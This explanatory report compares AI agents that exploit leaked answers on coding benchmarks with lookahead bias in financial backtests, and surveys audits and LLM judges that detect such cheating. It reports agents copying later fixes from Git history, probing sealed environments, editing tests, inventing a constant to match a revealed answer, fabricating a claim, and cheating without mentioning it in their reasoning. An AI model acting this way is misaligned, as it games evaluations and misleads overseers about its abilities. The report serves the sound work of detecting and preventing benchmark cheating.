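# Detecting agents that exploit leaked test information with tools from backtest forensics

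## What counts as passing a test with leaked information, and why compare it with a backtest?

Developers measure AI agents largely by setting them tasks that somebody has already solved. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command-line shell or a web search. If the agent can access the solution, a pass may show only that the agent found it. Finance has an older version of this problem. Investors backtest trading strategies by simulating them on past prices, and a strategy can look good because the simulation gave it future prices or because it was the luckiest of many candidates. Finance has statistical checks for both faults, and some of them suit agents better than others.

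*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. The task, taken from Ansible, an open-source program for administering many computers at once, was to write code that picks the best language setting available on a machine. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, listed the history of the relevant file, which included the change Ansible's developers had later made to solve the problem. The agent opened that change, read the whole solution and copied it. The automatic grader gave it full marks.

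Luo and colleagues call this an unearned pass, meaning one that does not show the ability the task's builders meant to measure. They also use the term for wrong or incomplete work that a weak grader accepts.

### How the answer stays within reach

Tasks like the Ansible one follow a method that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published in *SWE-bench* (2023). They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that developers had accepted and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of each change and dropped any pull request that didn't make at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

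Each task starts from a base state, the version of the code the agent is meant to work from. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a later benchmark with the same design, uses the code as it stood when somebody filed the issue. The agent receives the base state and the issue text, which according to the research group Epoch AI is what a maintainer of the project would see. It does not receive the reference fix (the change the developers accepted) or the hidden tests that came with it. The grader applies the agent's change, then runs the hidden tests and some older tests to check that nothing else has broken. Any change that passes them all counts, whether or not it resembles the reference fix.

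Builders usually produce the base state by copying the entire project, including its history in the version-tracking program Git, and resetting the copy to an earlier point. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that a reset moves a pointer without deleting anything, so later versions stay in Git's storage until somebody clears them out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) records that future versions containing the fix leaked this way in SWE-bench and again in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor.

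Answers can also leak by routes other than Git. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had left the internet on during its tests so that agents could install the software their tasks required. OpenAI's model o3 used the connection to look up newer versions of the code it was supposed to repair. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a benchmark that left the correct results in the graphics card's memory, where agents could read them. Even a hint can prompt an agent to look for the answer. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's analysis for the coding company Cursor, describes an agent that could not reproduce a bug in the small data tool jq because the machine had a copy of jq built after the repair. The agent inferred that a fix existed, which pushed it towards searching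 for one.

The harness is the software that runs the agent, gives it tools and controls what it can access. A trajectory is the record, in order, of what the agent did and saw in one attempt. In a sealed run, the testers have closed the known routes to leaked information.

### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have done on past data. The result is often summarized by the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's mean return, usually minus the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If a strategy earns 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and government bills pay 3%, its Sharpe ratio is (8 − 3)/10 = 0.5.

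Suppose a share rises or falls by 1% each day with equal chance, and the risk-free rate is zero. Holding the share every day earns nothing on average, so the Sharpe ratio is 0. If a programming error gives a trading strategy each day's closing price that morning, the strategy holds the share only on days when it will rise. It earns 1% on half the days and nothing on the rest, so its daily return has a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.5%, which gives a daily Sharpe ratio of 1. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 16.

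This is lookahead bias, in which a result is inflated because a simulated decision used information that was not yet available. Real prices produce jumps of the same order. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) backtested a simple linear model on large US companies and got a Sharpe ratio of 0.68 when the model used only information available at the time of each trade. When the model could use a day's full price record, including the close, to trade at that morning's opening price, the ratio rose by 21.65. Both versions were trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, so keeping the years in order did not prevent the bias.

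Data snooping means using the same data to find a result and to judge it, so that luck is mistaken for skill. It can happen without access to future prices. An analyst adjusts a setting, reruns the backtest, and keeps the change if the result improves. After enough rounds, the analyst has fitted the strategy to chance patterns in one period of history. The usual safeguard is a holdout, which is data reserved for the final evaluation. But as the textbook section *The Dangers of Backtesting* points out, test data that an analyst consults repeatedly has in effect become training data.

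The underlying statistical problem is multiple testing. The more candidates one tries, the better the best of them looks by chance. If 1,024 rules each toss a coin to predict whether the market will rise or fall in each of ten months, on average one rule will be right all ten times. That rule looks like a discovery when it is shown alone. *The Dangers of Backtesting* likens many published strategies to winning lottery tickets whose finders never mention how many tickets were sold. A reader can judge such a result only with a trial ledger, a record of every candidate that the search evaluated, including the discarded ones.

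### Three sources of inflated success

For agents, the counterpart of lookahead bias is a run-time leak, which is an answer, hidden test or later version that the agent can reach while it works. The Ansible fix was a run-time leak.

A memorised answer is one that the model absorbed in training, before the run began. CAISI separates memorisation from run-time leaks because a leak can spoil even a task published after the model's release, which the model cannot have memorised. Sealing the run does nothing about memory. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) could cut the network and purge later history from their test environment, but their only safeguard against recall was a written instruction to the agent. The problem looked less pressing in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues compared issues from before and after the start of that year, found little difference for most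 models, and thought it unlikely that models would cheat by reproducing a newer version of the code. Claude 2, the strongest model in that comparison, solved under 5% of the issues in either period, so there were few successes to explain.

Selection means running an agent several times and reporting the best outcome, which involves no forbidden information. According to the benchmark SWE-rebench, this practice can overstate what a model can do. Ludwig and colleagues ran a DeepSeek model on DeepSWE, a set of original programming tasks, without a network and with an instruction to work independently. Shortcuts contributed to a pass in only 0.3% of runs. The model solved 44.8% of tasks in an average single run, and 71.7% in at least one of three. The higher figure correctly measures how often one of three attempts succeeds if the hidden tests pick the winner. Presenting it as the result of a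 single attempt adds 27 points without any leak. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, avoid this by running every model five times on each benchmark and counting every failure.

Any evidence that an agent used a leak is in the run itself. When a run is selected because it got lucky, its trajectory can be spotless, and the evidence of selection is in the other attempts, which the reader may never see. The two faults therefore need different tests.

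| Finance | Agent evaluation |
|---|---|
| Decision date | Base state |
| Data available by the decision date | Issue text, and code and history up to the base state |
| Future prices | Later fix, hidden tests |
| Lookahead bias in the simulation | Run-time leak |
| Language model that read about the period in training | Memorised answer |
| Number of strategies tried | Number of attempts scored |
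| Sharpe ratio | Share of tasks passed |
| Live trading | New tasks |

### Where the comparison is loose

A backtest yields a long, noisy series of returns, and the size of the result is informative. The honest Sharpe ratios in the study by Zhang and colleagues never exceeded 0.93, so a ratio of 16 is itself a warning sign. A coding task mostly yields a pass or a fail, so a copied fix gets the same mark as an original one. Formulas that need a mean and a standard deviation of returns also have little data to use when an agent has made three attempts at a task.

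A trading rule uses future prices only if a programmer supplies them by mistake, but an agent can search for leaked information itself. Gui gave nine models 20 hard repair tasks in a sealed environment, with no network and no later history left in Git, and nearly all of them searched for the fix anyway. One model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at its base state and that the fix might have survived. It then searched Git's internal storage, tried the network and searched the disk for a second copy of the source. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action Gui attributes to ordinary engineering. An auditor can list a trading strategy's inputs by reading its code, but an agent's inputs depend on what it decides to look for.

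An agent can also do its own data snooping within a single attempt, which a ledger of attempts would record as one try. Luo and colleagues report a task based on Core War, a game in which small programs fight inside a simulated memory. The agent read the simulator's source and found that the random numbers depended on the contents of the competing programs. It then added values with no function to its own program, one after another, and kept the one that produced the most favorable random numbers.

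The comparison in the table's last row is also inexact. *The Dangers of Backtesting* reports the view that live trading is the only true test on unseen data, since next month's prices do not exist yet. A new task built from a recently accepted fix, however, already has an answer when it appears. Jimenez and colleagues proposed using new issues to guard against memorised answers. This works for that purpose, but a carelessly made copy of the project's history leaks a new fix as readily as an old one.

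### What counts as legitimate

Hardly anyone would defend the Ansible pass. The disagreements concern milder conduct, and auditors have drawn the line in quite different places.

Definitions differ most clearly on recall from training. Gui counts it as honest work because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. Ludwig and colleagues count it as a shortcut if the agent writes code reconstructed from memory, but not if it only reasons about what the developers' version might look like. The same trajectory can therefore count as a violation in one audit but not in the other.

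They also disagree about project history. Gui accepts a routine command that lists the full history, even if the list includes later versions, because engineers do this every day. Ludwig and colleagues permit access to the base state and what came before it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans Git's log and show commands and, where the harness cannot block them, fails any successful run that contains either. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also fails an agent that used the commands only to find out why someone wrote a line three years earlier. The same paper bans fetching web pages, though it notes that some issue texts link to material the agent needs. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work in conversation with users, is far more lenient about web lookups and counts one as cheating only if it returned an answer specific to the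 task and the agent used it.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how the agent behaved with what its score means. Luo and colleagues separate the two. They call a pass a violation only if there is evidence that the agent knowingly chose a concrete trick and that the trick affected its grade, but a pass without such evidence can still be unearned. So Gui can be right that an agent that remembers a fix has done nothing dishonest, even though its pass is weak evidence that it could repair a bug nobody has fixed.

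What a score means depends on what the test is meant to measure. Zhu and colleagues set a strict requirement that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability. CAISI asks what information would be available in the real setting. Jain accepts web access and project history in tests of how well agents use the resources around a real codebase, and objects only where the access changes what the score means. Engineers do search the web and read old versions at work, so a test of everyday usefulness can reasonably allow both. But an open bug has no finished fix on the web, in the history or in the model's memory. If a score on old bugs is supposed to predict work on new ones, the later fix inflates it, whichever of these sources it comes from. If the aim is only to get an old program running again, a sensible engineer would copy the published fix.

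## How often do agents look up the answer, and how reliably do their logs show it?

Auditors can trust a statistical test for leaked information only after trying it on runs where they already know whether the agent used a leak. They can find this out from the agent's trajectory by checking which files and web pages it opened and comparing them with the work it submitted. People cannot read thousands of trajectories, so auditors give most of the reading to other language models, which also make mistakes.

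### Scale AI's audit, step by step

The most detailed audit so far comes from Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro. They examined only runs that had received full marks, since they wanted to know what a pass is worth. Each run goes through up to four steps:

1. A program with fixed rules scans the trajectory for use of the project's Git history, contact with outside websites, and access to files that the grader depends on. If the agent looked at Git history, the program also compares what the agent saw with what it submitted. In one run, 78% of the names in the code overlapped.
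2. A language model, the primary judge, reads the trajectory, the scan's flags, the grader's output and the submitted work. It labels the pass as legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation. It reads every pass, including those the scan did not flag, and presumes a pass legitimate unless it finds evidence otherwise.
3. An opposing judge argues the other side. If the primary judge accepted the pass, the opposing judge tries to establish a violation, without seeing the earlier verdict. If the primary judge called the pass unearned, the opposing judge sees the verdict and the reasons for it, and tests whether the evidence holds.
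4. If the two judges disagree, a different model arbitrates. Disagreement changed the result in 7.9% of cases.

The judges call a pass a violation only if the trajectory shows a mechanism (a concrete way around the task or a deliberate misrepresentation), intent, and relevance to the grade. They don't require separate evidence of intent if the act is deceptive in itself.

A run on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, met all three criteria. The user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, which the agent was supposed to compute from an image. The agent instead invented a constant that produced an answer starting with those six characters. A run on MCP Atlas, which tests how well agents use online tools, did not meet all three. The agent fetched a web page, received only its opening words, and assured the user that the page ranked a certain artwork 17th. The judges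 called this pass unearned because the agent had probably made the claim up, but they found no sign that the claim targeted a weakness in the grader or had caused the pass.

### What the audit found

Luo and colleagues judged 3,810 passing trajectories from 29 cohorts, each consisting of one model's runs on one benchmark. The models passed 3,391 tasks, counting each task once per cohort. The judges found violations on 196 of these, or about 6%, and called another 117 unearned without a violation. SWE-Bench Pro accounted for fewer than one in seven of the passed tasks but 138 of the 196 with violations, mostly because agents could reach the developers' later fix in Git history. On MCP Atlas, no model's violation rate exceeded 4%.

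Violation rates on SWE-Bench Pro also differ widely between models. Luo and colleagues compared each company's models on the tasks that its two older models had both passed. They counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt at it was a violation.

| Model | Attempts per task | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 49 | 12 | 24% (15–38%) |
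| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 49 | 36 | 73% (60–84%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 36 | 4 | 11% (4–25%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 | 2 | 2% (1–7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 | 71 | 68% (59–76%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96 | 0 | 0% (0–4%) |

Chance alone cannot explain swings this large. Other auditors have found rates in the same range. Jain, for example, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro.

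Luo and colleagues nevertheless call their comparisons descriptive, mainly because the runs came from earlier evaluations with different settings. The rates describe these runs and may not reflect lasting tendencies of the models. Some harnesses may have left Git history or the internet open while others did not, and nobody equalized access afterwards. The fall from 73% to 11% could therefore come partly from changes in access, and the researchers do not attribute it to better alignment.

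The rates also cover only tasks that a model passed. An agent that stops copying may fail the task, which then drops out of its rate. Fable 5 passed 13 of the compared tasks that Fable 5.1 did not, and it committed violations on 12 of them. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%, so those 13 tasks account for about 7 points of the drop.

Unequal numbers of attempts distort the comparison in the other direction. Opus 4.7 had three chances per task to commit a violation and Fable 5 had one, so the rise between them would probably look steeper with equal attempts. The choice of tasks may also matter, since GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 of their tasks, which suggests the sample leaned towards tasks those models could pass.

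An unearned pass is also weak evidence of whether an agent could have solved the task itself. Fable 5 committed violations on 24 of the 36 shared tasks. Fable 5.1, a closely related model, passed all 36 with only four violations, so it must have passed at least 20 of those 24 without a violation that the judges could detect. It could evidently solve many of the tasks on which Fable 5 copied, so an auditor who assumed that Fable 5 could not have solved any of them would probably underrate Fable 5.

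### Closing a route without closing the leak

Luo and colleagues then repaired three of the leaking tasks. They checked that replaying the original agent's actions no longer retrieved the answer, ran new agents on the repaired tasks, and audited any passes in the same way.

In the Ansible task, the agent had copied the later fix from the project's history. A manual repair and an automatic one each removed the fix from the copy of the project that agents receive. The old actions then retrieved nothing, and new agents passed legitimately. The task's configuration also named the fix in a field that the harness never uses, so deleting that field would have looked like a repair but had no effect.

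Another task, from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, requires the agent to work out a machine-readable description of an industrial robot from 3D models of its parts. Three models had instead downloaded a published description, each from a different address. Blocking those three addresses would have left any others open, so the repair cut off network access entirely. In three new attempts per model, only Fable 5 passed, and only once, by measuring the parts and deriving the position of every joint from their shapes.

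The remaining repair failed at first because it removed the fix from Git history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere on the machine. The replay looked clean because it only repeated the old actions. When new agents tried the task, one attempt in seven read the hidden test. After Luo and colleagues removed that copy too, they ran another round in which one attempt passed legitimately and no agent reached the protected material.

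A successful replay therefore shows only that one route is closed. New attempts can show whether agents reach the same information by another route, but a few clean attempts are weak evidence that they don't. If one attempt in seven finds a leak, three attempts will all miss it about 63% of the time, since (6/7)³ ≈ 0.63. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 20 attempts. Luo and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to the agents and the number of attempts they tested.

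### Attempts are more common than successes

A violation rate counts only lookups that ended in a pass. In 2025, CAISI ran a language-model reviewer over the logs of its past evaluations and found that agents try far more often than they succeed. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string, GPT-5 successfully used an online solution three times, o3 did so once, and nine other models never did. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, o3 copied from newer code twice. Claude Opus 4 viewed later versions of the code in Git history, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. People confirmed every successful case, though CAISI warns that the reviewer may have missed others.

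Failed attempts to cheat occurred across most benchmarks and models. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench answer string without solving the challenge, some on most of their attempts, and none guessed correctly. Several models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the grader restores the tests before using them.

CAISI's low success rates resemble the 2% that Luo and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1 Codex, and are far below the rates for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences do not establish that the rate rises steadily with capability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested on hacking tasks sometimes attempted to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute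 tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter as well as its capability, which would fit the sudden drops at Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. AISI's counts include breaking into systems outside the task as well as looking up answers.

Gui caught nearly every model looking for the fix on 20 sealed tasks. No lookup could succeed on these tasks, so the results show only attempted lookups. The tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, all large open-source projects. Agents could read the code and plan a change but not edit anything, and each model tried each task three times.

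Gui grades lookups by how far they depart from normal engineering. The mildest kind is looking for later versions of the project through ordinary version-control tools or on the project's website. A more serious kind is searching Git's internal storage for versions that no branch or label points to. The most serious kind is searching the disk outside the project or testing the boundaries of the sealed environment.

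More models tended to try looking up the answer on harder tasks. Gui measures difficulty by how much a model's score varies between repeated runs, reasoning that a task the model only sometimes solves is at the edge of its ability. Only two tasks had no such attempts. They were to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice and to add a missing file-type label for an image format. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Gui chose all 20 tasks to be challenging, so the comparison includes few easy ones, and an agent has little reason to look for help with a one-line correction. Longer tasks may also draw more attempts simply because they give an agent more chances to look.

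Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model in Gui's study that did not look for the answer, and Gui infers from this that recent Claude models no longer have an earlier tendency to cheat. Jain's figure of 63% for the same model is hard to reconcile with that. The two studies used different tasks and harnesses, and Gui's agents could not edit code, so a model with a clean record in one setting may not have one in another.

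Agents still try to look up the answer when the environment is sealed. Ludwig and colleagues ran three models on a multilingual version of SWE-bench with later Git history removed. Their judges found attempts in 61% to 90% of runs with the network on and in 59% to 91% with it off. No search of the local Git history succeeded.

### How accurate are the judges?

To check their judges, Luo and colleagues had two of the paper's authors independently label 39 trajectories. The two agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases, or 87%. That sounds high, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. The formula is

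κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

An agreement score of 0 means the labelers agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. Two people who each call nearly every pass unearned will usually agree, even if they pick the exceptions at random. Here chance agreement was about 83%, so the labelers could beat it by at most about 17 percentage points.

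Whenever the two labellers disagreed, the same one was harsher. The published figures therefore fit only one breakdown: both labellers called 33 passes unearned and one legitimate, and they split on the other five. When the labels also separated violations from other unearned passes, the labellers agreed on 31 of the 39 cases, and the judges matched them on all 31.

This is good evidence that the judges recognize clear cases of unearned passes, but we can learn almost nothing from it about false alarms, since at most one of the 31 cases was legitimate. Leaving out the cases on which people disagreed also removed the hardest ones. Even with no errors in 31 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 9%.

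The audit's results put a tighter limit on false alarms. Across all five benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra passed 573 tasks and the judges reported one violation. Any false alarm would be counted as a reported violation, so the false-alarm rate for this model's passes is probably no higher than about 1%. The rate could be higher for agents that more often do things that look suspicious but are innocent.

Ludwig and colleagues report a larger check, with less favourable results. They used a panel of three language models that decides by majority vote. Two of the researchers labelled 400 runs by one model, on 100 tasks in four settings. In two of the settings, the agent was told to work independently. The table compares the two researchers' labels with the panel's on whether a shortcut had succeeded.

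| Setting (100 runs each) | Found by people | Found by judges | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, network on | 88 | 91 | 86 |
| No instruction, network off | 24 | 30 | 12 |
| Instruction, network on | 33 | 10 | 10 |
| Instruction, network off | 11 | 6 | 3 |

The judges caught 71% of the successful shortcuts that people had found and raised false alarms on 11% of the other runs. They caught 89% of attempts, with a false alarm rate of 13%. Accuracy varied widely between settings. With the network on and no instruction, people and judges nearly always agreed, because most successful shortcuts involved downloading the project's own code, which is easy to see in a log. With the network off, almost every success the judges reported involved recall, and people confirmed only 12 of 30. With both the network and the instruction, the judges missed 23 of the 33 shortcuts that people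 had found. The drop in shortcuts that Ludwig and colleagues measured after adding the instruction may therefore be partly due to the judges detecting a smaller share of them.

Neither column is a perfect standard. Each person labelled half the tasks, so nobody knows how often the two would have agreed. The sample was also weighted towards tasks whose outcomes differed between settings, which may have been harder to judge than average.

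Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, obtained much worse results on a deliberately difficult test. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 517 trajectories, about half of which contained one or more of 54 kinds of cheating, and had three software engineers check them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one trajectory at a time, while random guessing would score about 50%. The scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for both cheating and honest runs. GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it could compare several trajectories. The set includes subtle faults such as a needlessly complicated solution, and the researchers told Claude to avoid cheating that was easy to spot, so a downloaded fix is much easier to detect.

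Auditors can also reduce judging errors. CAISI found that its judges were more reliable when given the intended solution, and that clearer task rules reduced false alarms. It also combines the scores of several judges so that one model's occasional error counts for less.

### What a flag is worth

The value of a flag depends on how common violations are as well as on the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge flags a share *d* of real violations and a share *f* of clean passes, and that a share *p* of all passes are violations. The share of flags that are correct is

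*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Luo and colleagues found violations on about 1.5% of the tasks that Fable 5 passed on Terminal-Bench. If that is the true rate, 10,000 passes contain 150 violations. If the judge detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean passes, it flags 135 of those violations and 197 of the 9,850 clean passes. About 41% of its 332 flags would then be correct.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the rate for the same model was 73%. At that rate, 10,000 passes would contain 7,300 violations, and the judge would flag 6,570 of them along with 54 clean passes, so about 99% of its flags would be correct. If the judge had the accuracy that Ludwig and colleagues measured for successful shortcuts, about 9% of its flags would be correct in the previous example and about 95% on SWE-Bench Pro.

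When violations are rare, people have to read each flagged run before treating it as proof, which is feasible with 332 flags in 10,000 runs. Raw flags also distort the overall rate. In this example, the judge flags 3.3% of passes when the true rate is 1.5%, and 66% when it is 73%. So a statistical test that disagrees with the flags may be right on a fairly clean benchmark, but on a leaky one the flags are a good standard for checking the test.

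### What the logs leave out

An agent may recall an answer from training without leaving any trace in the log, and then even a perfect reader of the log couldn't detect it. The judges used by Ludwig and colleagues look for passages in which the agent writes that it is trying to remember the developers' code. In one of Gui's runs, the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrote that it recalled a fix in FFmpeg and then tried to download it, so the log contains both the memory and the attempt. If the model had typed the fix from memory without comment, the log would have contained only an ordinary edit.

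Agents do not always mention a lookup in their written reasoning. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. When asked afterwards, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The missing reasoning matters because monitoring a model's reasoning can work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

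Logs record an agent's downloads and searches through Git history even when its reasoning is missing. Without the reasoning, though, it is harder to establish intent, which Luo and colleagues require for a violation. If GPT-6 Astra had only written less about its motives, its lookups should have moved into the category of passes that are unearned but not violations. That category held 4 of its 96 passes on SWE-Bench Pro, so writing less about motives cannot explain the fall from GPT-5.6 Sol's 68%.

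Outsiders often have no logs to read. The SWE-bench project publishes trajectories for entries on its leaderboard, and CAISI notes that this let others assess the effect of the Git leak after it was discovered. CAISI also learned from posted transcripts that other evaluators were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, a setting it could not find in the benchmark's documentation. Some evaluators withhold their logs to protect commercial secrets or keep test questions private. CAISI suggests that they publish a representative sample, or at least describe their settings and how they checked for cheating. Even an official tester may see only part of the record. AISI, for example, did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A reader with only the final scores is in much the same position as an investor who has a fund's returns but not its trading rules.

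## How does finance check whether a backtest used information from the future?

An investor who has a fund's trading rules and data can rerun the backtest and look for decisions that used information before it was available. Every such check requires first knowing when each piece of information became available.

### Two dates for every figure

Point-in-time data records both the date each figure describes and the date it became available. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) calls these reference time and availability. Only the availability date determines whether a simulated decision may use the figure.

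Breitschwerdt (2015), in *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals*, illustrates the difference with the German company Siemens, whose 2012 financial year ended on September 30. (Breitschwerdt worked for S&P Capital IQ, which sells point-in-time data.) Siemens published three different figures for that year's operating income:

| Date of publication | Source | Operating income for 2012, in millions of euros |
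|---|---|---|
| November 8, 2012 | Press release, before the audit | 7,044 |
| November 28, 2012 | Audited report | 6,929 |
| November 27, 2013 | Restatement in the next year's results | 6,372 |

An ordinary database keeps one figure for Siemens's 2012 fiscal year, dates it September 30, 2012, and overwrites it at each revision. In a backtest run in 2014, the simulated investor therefore trades at the end of September 2012 on a figure that Siemens published almost 14 months later.

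Analysts who lack publication dates usually delay every figure by a fixed period. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), for example, adds 60 days to the end of each accounting period. A long enough delay stops a backtest from trading on results before their publication, but it cannot restore a figure that the database has overwritten. With a 45-day delay, a backtest run in 2014 would use 6,372 for a trade on November 15, 2012, when the public figure was 7,044. With a 75-day delay, it would have no figure on November 30, although Siemens had already published two.

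Breitschwerdt found that such revisions are common, with 78% of more than 5,500 companies in developed markets changing their audited annual revenue at least once within 400 days. The effect on backtests varies. For the 1,000 largest US companies, only 4 of 24 backtests with fixed delays differed from the point-in-time version by 0.05 percentage points a month or more. For the 1,000 largest European companies, a three-month delay reversed the ranking of two strategies, one that picked stocks with high earnings relative to their price and one that picked companies with a high cash return on their capital. The earnings strategy had the higher cumulative return in point-in-time data (335% against 252%) but the lower one with the delay (275% against 315%).

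### Why a correct split can still leak

The list of companies in a backtest needs dates too. Suppose an analyst trains a model on 2001 to 2004 and tests it on 2005 and 2006, with every price correct and in order. If the list comes from the end of 2006, it omits companies that collapsed or shrank during the test years. The analyst has then used information from the test years to choose the stocks, even though the model never trained on those years.

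Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann (2008), in *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, measured this effect without any forecasting model. They simulated buying equal amounts of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in January 2001 and holding them for six years. The portfolio earned 6.4% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 when they used the membership list from the end of 2006, but 2.3% a year with a ratio of 0.1 when they used the list from January 2001. Analysts could easily use the later list by mistake, because most standard databases did not record changes in an index's membership.

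Restated accounts cause the same problem. If a company reports poor results in the training years and revises them in the test years, a database that overwrites old figures puts the revision into the training data, even though the training years all come before the test years.

SWE-bench has a mild version of the survivor problem because it keeps only issues that developers later fixed. This selection does not reveal answers to an agent, but the agent's score may overstate how well it would do on all open issues, some of which may never have a good solution.

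Studies of trading agents often do not report basic precautions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies in which language-model agents traded in a backtest, simulation or live market. Only 50 reported splitting their data chronologically, and 48 reported controlling for survivorship bias.

### Breaking one rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues measure how much breaking a timing rule affects a backtest by running it twice, once with correct timing and once with a single rule broken. They call the difference the Leakage Gain.

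In the correct version, called the clean reference, the model scores every stock after the market closes on day *t*, using only information available by then. The backtest buys the highest-scoring tenth in equal amounts at the opening price on day *t* + 1. The model is trained to predict the return from that opening to the opening 5 or 20 trading days later. For each test year from 2016 to 2024, the model is fitted only to earlier data. The backtest charges trading costs of 0.05% of turnover.

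For any performance measure, such as the Sharpe ratio, the formula is

Leakage Gain = score with one rule broken − score in the clean reference.

Both runs share the same market, type of model, forecasting horizon and trading cost, so the changed rule accounts for the difference.

The two markets are large US companies and large Chinese companies. The six model families are

- momentum, a fixed rule that ranks stocks by their return over the past 20 days;
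- ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large coefficients;
- LightGBM, which combines many decision trees;
- a neural network that also receives data on related stocks;
- an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time; and
- a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

The next table gives the Leakage Gains in the Sharpe ratio for ridge regression at the five-day horizon. The clean ratio was 0.68 in the US and 0.84 in China.

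| Rule in the clean reference | Broken version | Gain, US | Gain, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and similar statistics look only backwards | They also include the next three days | 19.43 | 21.70 |
| Trade at the next day's opening | Trade at the same day's opening, using that day's full record | 21.65 | 26.16 |
| Scale the inputs using training data only | Scale them using all years | 0.00 | 0.00 |
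| Estimate links between stocks from past returns | Use returns from before and after the date | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Trade at the next day's opening | Trade at the same day's close | −0.03 | −0.16 |

Two of the violations greatly inflate the result, and the other three barely change it. The pattern held for the other models that learn from data, where each of the two large violations added at least 4 to the Sharpe ratio in both markets and at both horizons. For ridge regression, the gains were positive in all nine test years.

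This is probably because only the two large violations reveal much of the return the model is about to earn. If the model uses the full day's record to trade at that morning's opening price, its inputs already include the price movement it will earn that day. Looking three days ahead likewise reveals the first days of the holding period. Trading at the closing price is unrealistic if the model needs that price to decide, but the profit depends on the following day, which is not in the model's inputs. Rescaling the inputs with data from all years also uses the future, but it reveals almost nothing about which stocks will rise next.

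A Leakage Gain of zero therefore doesn't show that a backtest is free of leaks, because it measures only the size of a leak's effect, and a real leak can have no effect. This resembles the case in which Claude Opus 4 viewed later versions of a project but never found the official fix.

The fixed momentum rule helps locate the leak. Its score does not use the averages that look ahead, so that leak added nothing to its Sharpe ratio. The score does use the day's closing price, and trading at that morning's opening price added 5.41 to the ratio in the US at the five-day horizon.

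The small gains may be noise. For LightGBM in China, trading at the same day's close added 0.48 to a clean ratio of 0.93, which would matter to an investor. But the same violation lowered the Transformer's ratio by 0.31 at the 20-day horizon, and Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for these three violations.

The clean reference may also contain some information from the future, because Zhang and colleagues did not reconstruct which companies belonged to each index at the time. Their US data contain between 422 and 439 stocks on every day from 2010 to 2024, which suggests that most of them are survivors. Subtracting one run from the other removes the survivorship bias they share, so the Leakage Gains are more trustworthy than the clean ratios.

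A leak can also make a strategy look worse. *QuantCortex* (Chan and Lee, 2026) kept every portfolio decision the same but credited each new portfolio with the return from just before it could trade. This raised some results, lowered others, and sometimes changed which strategy ranked first. For example, a rule that buys funds after their prices fall would be credited with the loss that prompted the purchase.

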